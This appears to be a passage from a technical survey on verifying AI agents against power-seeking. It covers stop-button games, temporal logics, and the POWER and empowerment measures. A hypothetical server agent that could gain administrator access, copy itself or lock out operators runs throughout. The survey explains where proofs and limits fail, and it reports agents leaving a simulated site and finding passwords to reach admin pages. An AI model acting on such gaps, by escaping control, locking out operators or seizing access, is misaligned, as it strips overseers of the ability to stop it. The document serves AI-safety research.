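All these methods require someone to find a suitable invariant or function V. Sogokon and colleagues note that finding invariants can be difficult, but it is easy for the server agent. The set containing Start, the ordinary account, Done and Off includes neither Copy nor Lock. From the ordinary account, the agent can reach only Done or Off, which are permanent. It can leave the set only by requesting the administrator account at Start. "Never reach Copy or Lock" therefore reduces to one region specification, that the agent requests the ordinary account for every x from 0 to 1.

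Policy A satisfies this specification, and a verifier can prove this quickly. Policy B violates it at any load above 0.9. The specification also rules out an agent that would use the administrator account only to finish the task. The construction of W would allow that agent, because it forbids only the moves from the administrator account to Copy and Lock, but the verifier would then need to check what the agent does after gaining access to the account.

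Suppose an engineer swaps what the two requests do, so that asking for the ordinary account gives the agent administrator access. The network still satisfies the specification, and the proof is still correct. But the agent gets administrator access in every run, and the proof does not rule out its going on to Copy or Lock. The guarantee depended on both the region specification and a claim about the server, and the swap made that claim false.

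### When the model is slightly wrong

Model errors are usually less dramatic, and we can bound the effect of small ones. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability that the next state falls in any given set is within ε of the true probability. Then for any policy, the probability of a bad event within H steps differs between the model and the world by at most Hε.

To see why, imagine a series of worlds. World 0 follows the model at every step, World 1 follows the true probabilities for the first step and the model after that, and so on up to World H, which follows the true probabilities throughout. Each world differs from the one before it at only one step, which changes the probability of the bad event by at most ε. The probabilities in World 0 and World H therefore differ by at most Hε.

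If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, the probabilities can differ by up to 0.1, so a bad event that is impossible in the model could have a nearly 10% chance of happening in reality. Suppose a server fault gives administrator access in one of every 1,000 requests for the ordinary account, and the model leaves this out. Over 100 requests, the chance that the agent gets administrator access at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. After 1,000 steps, Hε reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the added risk below 0.1% over a million steps, ε would have to be at most one in a billion.

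Errors don't always build up like this. A model can give a set of possible next states instead of a probability for each one. If the true next state is always in that set, a proof based on an invariant remains valid for any number of steps. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* uses this approach and assumes only that the aircraft's motion stays within certain bounds. The guarantee depends on those bounds. When the researchers relaxed them, potentially unsafe encounters appeared.

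A system that corrects itself can also tolerate errors. If V falls by 10% at each step but disturbances add at most 1 unit per step, then once V is below 10 it never rises above 10, because 10% of 10 is enough to offset the largest disturbance. Li and colleagues show how a verifier can check a condition of this kind.

The agent's estimate of its own state can be wrong too. Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position on a taxiway from camera images. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the estimation errors remained within limits that covered 99.68% of the errors on test images from a flight simulator. The proof doesn't cover larger errors, which may be more common with real cameras.

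All these cases require a limit on the model's error that holds in every state the agent might reach. Engineers can often justify such a limit for a car's brakes. For an agent that writes software or browses the web, the state includes other people's programs and how people respond to messages, and nobody has a complete list of what each action could do. The likely mistake is to omit a route entirely, as a model of the server might omit an unlocked backup system. If that route always works, the model's error at that state is 1, even if the model is accurate everywhere else. An agent seeking what the route leads to is also more likely than a random test to find the route.

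A model that predicts well on average may therefore still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a learned environment model is safe, because errors at any stage, from observation to planning, can lead to unsafe decisions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers propose making an explicit environment model part of every powerful AI system's safety case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

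Under the proposal, a guarantee needs a model of the world that includes every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too many possibilities. The model can be incomplete in other respects, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. For example, a model for the dosing network can leave out traffic, but a general assistant with internet access would need a model that leaves out very little.

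Critics mostly doubt that anyone could build such a model for an open-ended system, or know that it was good enough. A proof can't settle this, because any proof about the world assumes some description of it. Supporters hope AI systems will help write and check the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work in which the error of a learned model can be measured. That would give an estimate of ε, but only for situations the data cover, so the estimate could still miss an overlooked route.

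The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme that originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement has become less likely. The plan also moves £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and verification.

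ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme has dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents. ARIA says it made the change because rapid AI progress made security more urgent and disproved an earlier assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The new focus also suits the method. The rules of a programming language or a processor are written down exactly, so a model of software can be far more accurate than a model of a hospital or a supply chain.

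The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its plans still include modelling physical systems. They also include monitoring that would compare a system's observations with its model's predictions and raise an alarm if they disagree. On the server, this monitoring could reveal the engineer's swap the first time a request for the ordinary account returned administrator access, but the agent would already have that access by then.

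## Logics for what an agent can enforce

In the models described so far, the agent is the only decision-maker. But operators make decisions too, and much of the worry about power is about what one party can make happen against another's wishes. For example, an agent with administrator access might never lock anyone out, but the operators could no longer be sure of preventing it. Computer scientists have developed logics for stating such abilities exactly. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002).

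### Players, moves and strategies

An ATL formula describes a game with a set of players, a set of states, and a list of the moves open to each player in each state. At every step, all the players move at once, and their moves together determine the next state. A play is a trajectory of the game. A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's next move based on the states so far, so an agent's policy is one of its strategies.

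If A is a group of players, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the members of A have strategies that make φ true whatever the other players do. A letter after the brackets shows when φ has to be true:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | A can make φ true in the next state |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ | A can keep φ true always, starting now |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ | A can make φ true eventually (or φ is true already) |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) | A can make ψ true eventually and keep φ true until then |

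Formulas can also contain "not", "and" and "or", and one statement about ability can appear inside another. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski note in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) that this nesting is sometimes needed to express that one agent can give another an ability or take it away.

If A is empty, nobody is trying to make φ true, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ is true in every play. If A contains all the players, they can produce any play by cooperating, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that φ is true in some play.

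### Computing an ability

Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a train and a gate controller. In each state, only one of the two has a choice.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Train | Outside, Requested |
| Requested | Controller | Granted, Outside (a refusal), Requested (a delay) |
| Granted | Train | Inside, Outside |
| Inside | Controller | Inside, Outside |

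To find the states where the train can eventually force its way inside, an algorithm works backwards:

1. Start with the set of states where the goal is already true, which here contains only Inside.
2. Add every state from which the train can force the next state to be in the set. This adds Granted, because the train can choose to enter.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing. Requested doesn't qualify, because the controller can refuse. Outside doesn't either, because it leads only to itself and Requested.

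The train can therefore force entry only once it has permission. If the train and the controller cooperate, the same algorithm adds Granted, then Requested, then Outside, so together they can get the train inside from any state. Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the algorithm always finishes. It is called a fixed-point algorithm because it stops when another round wouldn't change the set. For "always", the algorithm instead removes states from which A can't force the play to stay in the set, as in the construction of the safe set W.

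The train cannot force entry if the controller can refuse forever. Alur and colleagues show that if the model assumes the controller must keep granting some requests when it receives endlessly many, the train can force entry from Outside by asking repeatedly.

### The server agent and a stop button

Suppose a human h can press stop at any step while the server agent a is running. We can model this as a game between the two. The game does not include the load, because it leaves the agent's choice at Start open.

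| State | Next state if the human does nothing | Next state if the human presses stop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ordinary account or Waiting | Off |
| Waiting (two steps) | Administrator account | Off |
| Ordinary account | Done or Off | Off |
| Administrator account | Done, Off, Copy or Lock | Off, unless the agent moves to Copy or Lock in the same step |
| Done | Done | Off |
| Off | Off | Off |
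| Copy, Lock | No change | No change |

The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F Off means that the human can force Off. The algorithm starts with Off and adds Start, Waiting, the ordinary account and Done, because the human can force Off from each of them by pressing stop. It never adds the administrator account, where the agent might move to Copy just as the human presses stop. The formula is therefore true at Start and false at the administrator account.

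The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F Off means that the human keeps that ability in every play. It is false at Start because in one play the agent requests the administrator account and the human does nothing for three steps. It becomes true if the operators remove the administrator request from the server.

The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F Off means "the agent can force the loss of that ability", with ¬ standing for "not". It is false at Start, because the human could press stop at once. But the loss occurs if the agent requests the administrator account and nobody presses stop. An overseer who checked only what the agent could force would miss the danger that arises if the human looks away for three steps.

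None of these formulas refers to the agent's policy, so their truth values are the same whether the server runs policy A, which never requests administrator access, or policy B. To find out what a given policy will do, a verifier has to build the policy's choices into the model, which leaves the human as the only player. The human then keeps the ability to force Off in every play under policy A, but loses it under policy B if the load is above 0.9 and nobody presses stop in time.

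Including the agent's policy in the model can also change what the human can do. Suppose an agent always requests the administrator account but uses it only to finish the task. If the model includes this policy, the human can force Off even after the agent gets the account, because the agent never moves to Copy or Lock. If the model leaves the agent's behaviour open, the human can't force Off at that point. The first result is correct as long as the agent keeps its policy. The second also covers what could happen if the agent retrained itself or was replaced, so it seems a better basis for a specification when the agent's goal is unknown.

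Given the model, a region specification can express the stricter requirement. The algorithm lists the states in which the human can force Off, and staying within those states is a safety property. The server agent meets this requirement exactly when it requests the ordinary account for every load from 0 to 1, which is the same specification that kept it out of Copy and Lock. That specification rejected some harmless policies before, but it rejects none under this requirement, because any administrator access ends the human's ability to force Off. So for one definition of taking power from an operator, finitely many input-output constraints are enough if the environment model is correct.

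### Comparing strategies

A complete list of possible plays doesn't determine which outcomes each player can force. Suppose an engineer changed the server so that pressing the stop button always took effect before the agent's move. The human could then force Off at the administrator account, but the possible plays would be the same as before, because the agent could still reach Copy or Lock whenever the human did nothing. Alur and colleagues make the same point with two models of a process and its environment that allow the same plays. The environment can keep two variables equal only in the model where it can react to the process within a single step.

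Also, if one player can't force an outcome, it doesn't follow that another player can prevent it. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to one of two backup servers while a human, at the same moment, disconnects one of them. Neither can be sure of succeeding. Alur and colleagues explain that in games where the players take turns, either a group can force an outcome or the other players can prevent it.

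ATL formulas assert that strategies exist but don't name them. Strategy logic does. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, use ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for "there is a strategy x", y for "for every strategy y", and (a, x) for "player a follows x". Their example is

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ y (α, x)(β, x)(γ, y) G ¬fail,

which means that α and β can avoid failure by following the same strategy, whatever γ does. ATL can express that α and β can avoid failure together, but not that one shared strategy is enough. The difference could matter for two copies of the same AI agent, which run the same policy.

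Naming strategies also makes it possible to see how a single strategy performs against different opponents. The server's operators want a rule for pressing stop that keeps the agent out of Copy and Lock whatever it does, but still lets a cooperative agent finish the task:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ( ⟨⟨z⟩⟩ (h, x)(a, z) F Done ∧ y (h, x)(a, y) G ¬(Copy ∨ Lock) ).

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Pressing stop at once would meet only the second condition, because the task would never get done. The formula is still true at Start, because the human can choose to press stop only if the agent is waiting for administrator access. An agent that requests the ordinary account can then finish, and one that requests the administrator account never gets it.

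### How hard the formulas are to check

Model checking tests whether a formula is true in a given model. For ATL, Alur and colleagues proved that this takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. It can still take a long time because the number of transitions can be enormous. For example, a server with 30 on/off settings has more than a billion states.

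Formulas in more expressive logics can take longer to check. ATL* can combine temporal conditions freely, as in "either the agent eventually stops making requests, or the human answers infinitely many of them". The time to check an ATL* formula can grow doubly exponentially with its length. For strategy logic, the growth can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. Mogavero and colleagues also studied a restricted version of strategy logic in which each formula has only one temporal goal, and checking it is no harder than checking ATL*. The formula for two agents with a shared strategy fits this version, but the operators' formula doesn't, because it has two goals.

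All these results assume that every player sees the whole state. With imperfect information, a player must make the same move in any two situations it can't tell apart. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) reports that the fixed-point algorithm can't be adapted to this case. The algorithm chooses a move for each state separately, so it could have the human press stop at Waiting and do nothing at the ordinary account. A human who couldn't tell which account the agent had requested couldn't follow that strategy.

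The difficulty then depends on how much the players can remember:

| Players with imperfect information | Difficulty of checking ATL |
|---|---|
| No memory of earlier states | Decidable, but at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Perfect memory, one player's ability at a time | Decidable in exponential time |
| Perfect memory, a group's joint ability | Undecidable |

Alur and colleagues had announced the undecidability result based on unpublished work. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, they construct a game in which players 1 and 2 try to avoid an error state whatever player 3 does. Every second level of the tree of possible plays represents the contents of the machine's tape at one moment, and the levels in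 between represent the change from one moment to the next. Player 1 can't distinguish certain neighbouring branches, and player 2 can't distinguish certain others, so a move that represents the machine's next step in one branch forces a matching move in the next branch. This passes the information along the tape. The two players can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could check every such formula would solve the halting problem.

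This could affect the oversight of AI systems, because a team whose members each see a different part of a system is a group of this kind. A verifier could still check what a single human with a stop button can force, although this might take exponential time.

Puta fixed bound on the players' memory makes the problem decidable for groups. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) shows that the problem is then in the same complexity class as for players with no memory. If their memory only has to be finite, the problem is as hard as with perfect memory in the cases studied. Someone therefore has to choose the bound in advance, as with Chow's method for testing machines. Mikulski and colleagues instead split the problem into separate checks of each agent against a simplified description of the others. If the checks succeed, the group has the ability, even if the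 agents have perfect memory. With the simpler of their two methods, a failed check doesn't prove that the group lacks it.

### Neural agents, a rocket and proposed strategies

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) presents the first method for checking strategic abilities in systems that contain neural networks. Each agent observes its surroundings through a ReLU network and chooses actions by ordinary programmed rules. Because the problem is undecidable without a time limit, the method covers only what a group of agents can bring about within a fixed number of steps. It translates the question into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables represent whether each ReLU node is active and which actions the agents choose.

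They tested the method on two aircraft, both using VerticalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system made up of nine networks with 315 hidden nodes each. Every second, each pilot could choose between two accelerations, so five seconds allowed 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. They checked whether one pilot could ensure a vertical separation of more than 100 feet after a given number of steps, whatever the other did.

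The results depended heavily on the starting positions. When the other aircraft started about 50 or 90 feet above, the fastest version of the method answered every question up to five steps within ten seconds. When it started about 10 feet above or 30 feet below, no version got beyond three steps within an hour. A positive answer may also overstate what a real pilot could guarantee, because the model lets a pilot's choice at each step depend on the full state of both aircraft, even though the pilot observes only their own aircraft's climb rate and the latest advisory. A later paper, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024), considers systems with any number of such agents.

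In a physical system, a controller often cannot guarantee an outcome with certainty. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025) use a probabilistic version of ATL to study Perun, a Polish rocket that carries experiments up to 150 kilometres high. A typical question is whether the flight controller can keep the rocket on a safe path with at least a given probability, despite changes in the weather. The controller's options include shutting down the engine. They base the model's transitions on recorded flight data.

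"Can" has two meanings when players have imperfect information. On the objective reading, players can enforce an outcome if some strategy works from the actual state. On the subjective reading, the strategy must work from every state that looks the same to them. Someone who doesn't know the code for a stop button can force Off only in the objective sense, because entering the right digits would work. A safety case that relies on human intervention should use the subjective reading.

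Natural ATL limits how complicated a strategy can be. A strategy is a list of rules of the form "if this condition is true, take this action", and the total length of the conditions can be at most k. The opponents' strategies have no such limit. The operators' solution is a strategy of this kind: "if the agent is waiting for administrator access, press stop; otherwise, do nothing". Natural ATL describes human oversight more realistically than ordinary ATL, in which a human can follow any rule, however complicated.

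The number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with k. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) avoided trying them all by having the open language model Qwen3-32B propose strategies, which a conventional model checker accepted or rejected. They built a set of 4,211 problems and report 92% accuracy. The method handled models with up to 50 states, groups of 11 agents and a limit of k = 100.

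The model checker ensures that every accepted strategy works, but a strategy may exist even if the language model finds none. This matters because a system's safety often depends on what someone can't do. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues note in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) that many security requirements state that unauthorised users are unable to compromise a system. In a game where players take turns and see everything, a verifier could prove this by finding a strategy with which the defenders always succeed. If players move at the same time, the defenders may have no such strategy even when the attackers can't be sure of succeeding.

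### Modelling a language-model agent

A language-model agent acts by writing text, and its surroundings include other software and people. Before ATL can apply to it, someone has to reduce all this to a game:

- **Moves.** The model must group the agent's possible outputs into a manageable list, such as requesting an account, running a program or sending a message. If "run a program" includes programs that copy the agent, that possibility must appear in the transitions.
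- **States.** The model must record everything that affects later abilities, such as permissions, running copies of the agent and notes it has left for itself.
- **Other people.** The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ assumes that everyone except the agent might work against it. If the agent could persuade an employee to grant it access, the formula would underestimate what it could achieve. Putting the employee in the agent's group would correct this.
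- **Observation and timing.** The model must state what the human can see and whether pressing stop takes effect before the agent's next move.

A cautious modeller can include every move the agent might have and only those human moves that are certain to work. If the human can force Off in this model, they should also be able to in reality, as long as the model includes every route open to the agent. If the human can't force Off in the model, the result may be inconclusive, because some of the agent's moves may not be possible in practice. Jamroga and colleagues show how a logic with more than two truth values can represent such results.

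Language models can help write the formal descriptions, but they make many mistakes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. It also describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The experiment illustrates how easily a designer can overlook a route, though the review gives most of its main findings the lowest rating for certainty because each depends on only one or two studies.

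Unlike a proof about the agent's policy, a model of what the agent can force doesn't need the network that chooses between moves. It needs a list of the possible moves, so the size of a language model is no obstacle. But it still gives only a yes or no answer, and doesn't measure how much more the agent could do with an administrator account than with an ordinary one.

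## Measures of power

POWER and empowerment are numerical measures, unlike ATL, which gives yes-or-no answers. POWER is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Empowerment is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its future.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view power is a disposition, because it concerns how well an agent would do if it had various goals, whichever goal it actually has. Given a reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect from state s. Averaging V*(s) over many reward functions therefore gives a first measure of power.

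Suppose each state of the server has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in Off stays there and collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the average optimal value of Off is 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.9 and 50 when γ = 0.99.

This number includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which no choice can change. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even though an agent in Off controls nothing. Turner and colleagues correct both problems:

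POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. The remaining rewards start one step later, so their weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, which keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards.

At Off, POWER is now 1/2 for every γ. From the ordinary account, the agent can move to whichever of Done and Off has the higher reward and stay there. The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the ordinary account has a POWER of 2/3, and the administrator account, which leads to four permanent states, has 4/5. No state on this server could have more than 9/10, the average of the highest reward among all nine states.

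Turner and colleagues define power-seeking as a comparison between actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. At Start, a request for the ordinary account leads to a state with a POWER of 0.667. A request for the administrator account leads to the first waiting state, from which the agent must pass through the second waiting state and the account itself before it can choose where to end up. The POWER of the first waiting state is

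(1 − γ) × 1/2 + (1 − γ)γ × 1/2 + γ² × 4/5 = 1/2 + 0.3γ².

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is 0.743, so requesting the administrator account seeks more POWER, but with γ = 0.1 it is 0.503, so the request doesn't. The answer changes at about γ = 0.745, although the server and its accounts stay the same.

### Empowerment

Empowerment needs no goals or rewards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed it from the theory of communication, in which the capacity of a channel is the most information that a receiver can get from a sender. Here the agent's next n actions are the message, and its sensor reading after those n steps is what arrives:

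empowerment = max I(A; S).

I(A; S) is the mutual information between the sequence of actions A and the later sensor reading S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions at random.

If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. Over one step, empowerment is 0 bits at Off, 1 bit at the ordinary account and 2 bits at the administrator account. Randomness in the outcomes lowers empowerment. The mouse on ice has 0.19 bits instead of 1 because it slips to the wrong side a quarter of the time.

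Only effects that the agent can perceive count. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see that a person can make a certain neuron fire, but the person will never know this without perceiving the result. If the server agent couldn't tell Copy from Done, the administrator account would have log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. For safety, it seems better to use the states of the environment model, because a copy of the agent matters whether or not the original can detect it.

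The horizon n matters much as the discount factor does for POWER. The first waiting state has 0 bits at n = 1 and n = 2 but 2 bits at n = 3, while the ordinary account has 1 bit at every horizon. An overseer who looked only two steps ahead would conclude that requesting administrator access reduces an agent's control.

The two measures can also differ on which position offers more control. In a small version of an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent enters one of two rooms and then moves to one of two gardens, where it stays. In a divided building, each room leads to a different garden, and in a linked building, each room leads to both. Empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, because the agent can always bring about exactly two situations. But with uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the divided building and 0.667 in the linked one, because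 the linked building always lets the agent choose both the better room and the better garden, while the divided building may force a trade-off.

This disagreement depends on the choice of S. The definition of empowerment also allows S to be the whole sequence of readings instead of the last one, and the buildings then have 1 and 2 bits of empowerment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such an adjustment is possible, but consider POWER better suited to decision processes because it is based on optimal value.

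### What a state offers and what a policy does

POWER and empowerment both describe an agent's position. Policies A and B have the same POWER and the same empowerment at Start, since neither measure depends on what the agent will choose. To measure the influence that a particular policy exerts, researchers drop the maximum from the definition of empowerment and calculate the mutual information for the agent's own choices. They call the result effective empowerment. These are the values at Start, one step ahead:

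| Policy | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|
| Policy A, always ordinary | 0 bits |
| Always administrator | 0 bits |
| Policy B, if the recorded state leaves out the load | 0.47 bits |
| A coin toss between the two accounts | 1 bit |

The coin toss achieves the maximum, which is the empowerment of Start. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0, because once the state is known, the action gives no further information about the future. Policy B also scores 0 if the recorded state includes the load. An agent that copied itself at every opportunity could therefore have no effective empowerment.

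The measure is more useful for language-model agents, because their actions vary with the task they are given and with random sampling. A high score then means that different actions reliably lead to different futures.

### Estimating influence from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate effective empowerment from records of what an agent read and wrote. In a small game, one could simply count how often each action leads to each state. With text, a count would treat "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" as different states. Their method, EELMA, avoids this in four steps:

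1. From each recorded run, take an observation, the action that followed, and a later observation after a random delay.
2. Use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that descriptions of the same situation get similar lists.
3. Train networks to pick out the true later observation from a set taken from other runs, once with only the current observation as a clue and once with the action as well.
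4. Average the difference between the two resulting scores. The more the action helps to predict what comes later, the larger the difference.

EELMA's estimates of effective empowerment had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the true values in grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where effective empowerment could also be calculated directly. When a language model reworded the observations in the grid world, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for direct counting.

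The results for reworded descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi are less convincing. Song and colleagues report a typical error of 0.127 bits, but in an appendix they give an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the true average was 0.295 bits. An average that far off implies a typical error of at least 0.27 bits, unless the two calculations weight the puzzle's states differently.

They then compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, correlated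 with reward even less.

The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly at tasks on a simulated Reddit but still scored fairly high on empowerment, because in about 40% of runs it left the simulation for outside websites. Counting these exits makes the score a worse measure of competence, but an overseer would want to know about them. The measure is harder to defend in a customer-service test, where small models scored higher than large ones because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

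In the test closest to the server agent, Song and colleagues changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password before it could reach the administrator's pages. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's average score was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for invalid ones. (Mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the estimator.) EELMA's inputs didn't identify logging in as important, so a monitor might use such scores to find important moments in a long record.

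These scores don't show that GPT-4o wanted access, because the task required the login and the standard instructions mentioned the page that listed the passwords. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking, and suggest using EELMA as a preliminary screen. This is practical because training the estimator added only about 5% to the resources needed to collect the WebArena runs.

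### Limits on POWER as specifications

Setting a limit on a measure of power can turn it into a specification. For example, the limit could forbid any action that leads to an expected POWER more than ε above that of a default action. On the server, suppose the default is to request the ordinary account. With γ = 0.9, the administrator request leads to an expected POWER of 0.743, which is 0.076 above the default's 0.667. If ε is 0.05, the limit forbids the administrator request, and the agent satisfies the limit at Start exactly when it requests the ordinary account for every load from 0 to 1.

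POWER can be used to specify power-seeking by inputs and outputs in any small environment where the agent can observe the state. One can calculate POWER for every state in advance, list the permitted actions in each, and give the list to a network verifier. A network then avoids power-seeking in this sense if and only if it satisfies this finite set of input-output constraints. But the list depends on several choices unrelated to the network.

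With a limit of ε = 0.1, the specification allows the administrator request when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but forbids it when γ is 0.99, because the difference grows to 0.127.

POWER also depends on the reward distribution. Turner and colleagues note that a distribution with all its weight on one state's reward gives that state the highest POWER, even if the agent can do nothing there. If the only goal considered is to be in Done, the ordinary account has a POWER of 1 and the first waiting state has 0.81, so an agent that requests administrator access gives up power. Uniform rewards don't favour any state, but POWER still depends on how the modeller divides the situation into states. If the modeller splits Done into three states according to the format of the finished report, the ordinary account leads to four permanent states and has a POWER of 0.8. The administrator account leads to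 six and has 0.857, which leaves the first waiting state with 0.789. Requesting administrator access then no longer counts as seeking more POWER, although nothing about the server has changed.

A model that stops too early causes a worse problem. Copy, Lock, Done and Off are all permanent, so each has a POWER of 1/2. Once the agent has administrator access, the limit treats locking out the operators the same as switching off. If the model followed the copy further and gave it a choice of ten permanent outcomes, Copy would have a POWER of 0.91.

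POWER also counts options that an agent could easily get as if it already had them. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an agent can log in to an administrator account and log out again in one step each, and γ = 0.99, then logging in raises its POWER by at most 0.01 compared with its default of doing nothing, whatever the account lets it do. A rule that limits increases in POWER to 0.05 would therefore never prevent the login. POWER reasonably describes what the agent could achieve, but operators usually also care whether an agent that could take a password has taken it.

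The definition assumes that the agent would find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues remark that, by this standard, anyone can win the lottery, because some choice of ticket would win. They also define a version of POWER based on the best policies that the agent knows. If the server agent didn't know how to copy itself or lock anyone out, its administrator account would have a POWER of only 2/3 until it learned how. Anyone using this version in a specification would need to keep track of what the agent knows. The original version overestimates the power of a limited agent, which is usually safer than underestimating it.

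Finally, these measures take a lot of computation. POWER requires an optimal policy for each of many reward functions. For empowerment, an agent with ten actions has 10²⁰ possible action sequences over 20 steps, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) describes exact calculation as generally intractable in large state spaces. Approximations such as EELMA can be used to screen for unusual behaviour, but a limit on power needs a guaranteed upper bound. EELMA doesn't provide one, because it subtracts one approximate score from another and its estimate can be too high or too low.

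Using either measure to train an agent would be riskier than using it as a limit. Some researchers reward agents for their own empowerment to encourage exploration. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that such an agent would seek control even where control brought no other reward. Their argument is purely theoretical.

### Maximising human power

An alternative is to measure what people can do and have an AI system protect or increase it. This would detect a lockout that the agent's own POWER misses. But if the system considers only one person's power, it may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds to maximise one user's effective empowerment while a bystander pursued other goals. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts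 at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, but the boxes they moved to suit the user sometimes blocked the bystander.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that covers everyone affected. For each person, they list many possible goals, each of which is to reach a certain set of states. They estimate the probability p that the person would achieve each goal, given how people and the AI system are likely to behave, and define the person's power as

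log₂ Σ p²,

where the sum is over the goals. A person who can choose between k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

On the server, if the agent will finish the task unless someone presses stop, the operator can bring about either Done or Off and so has 1 bit of power. After a lockout, the operator has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power with a formula that gives the most weight to those who have the least. Under this formula, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to 0 bits.

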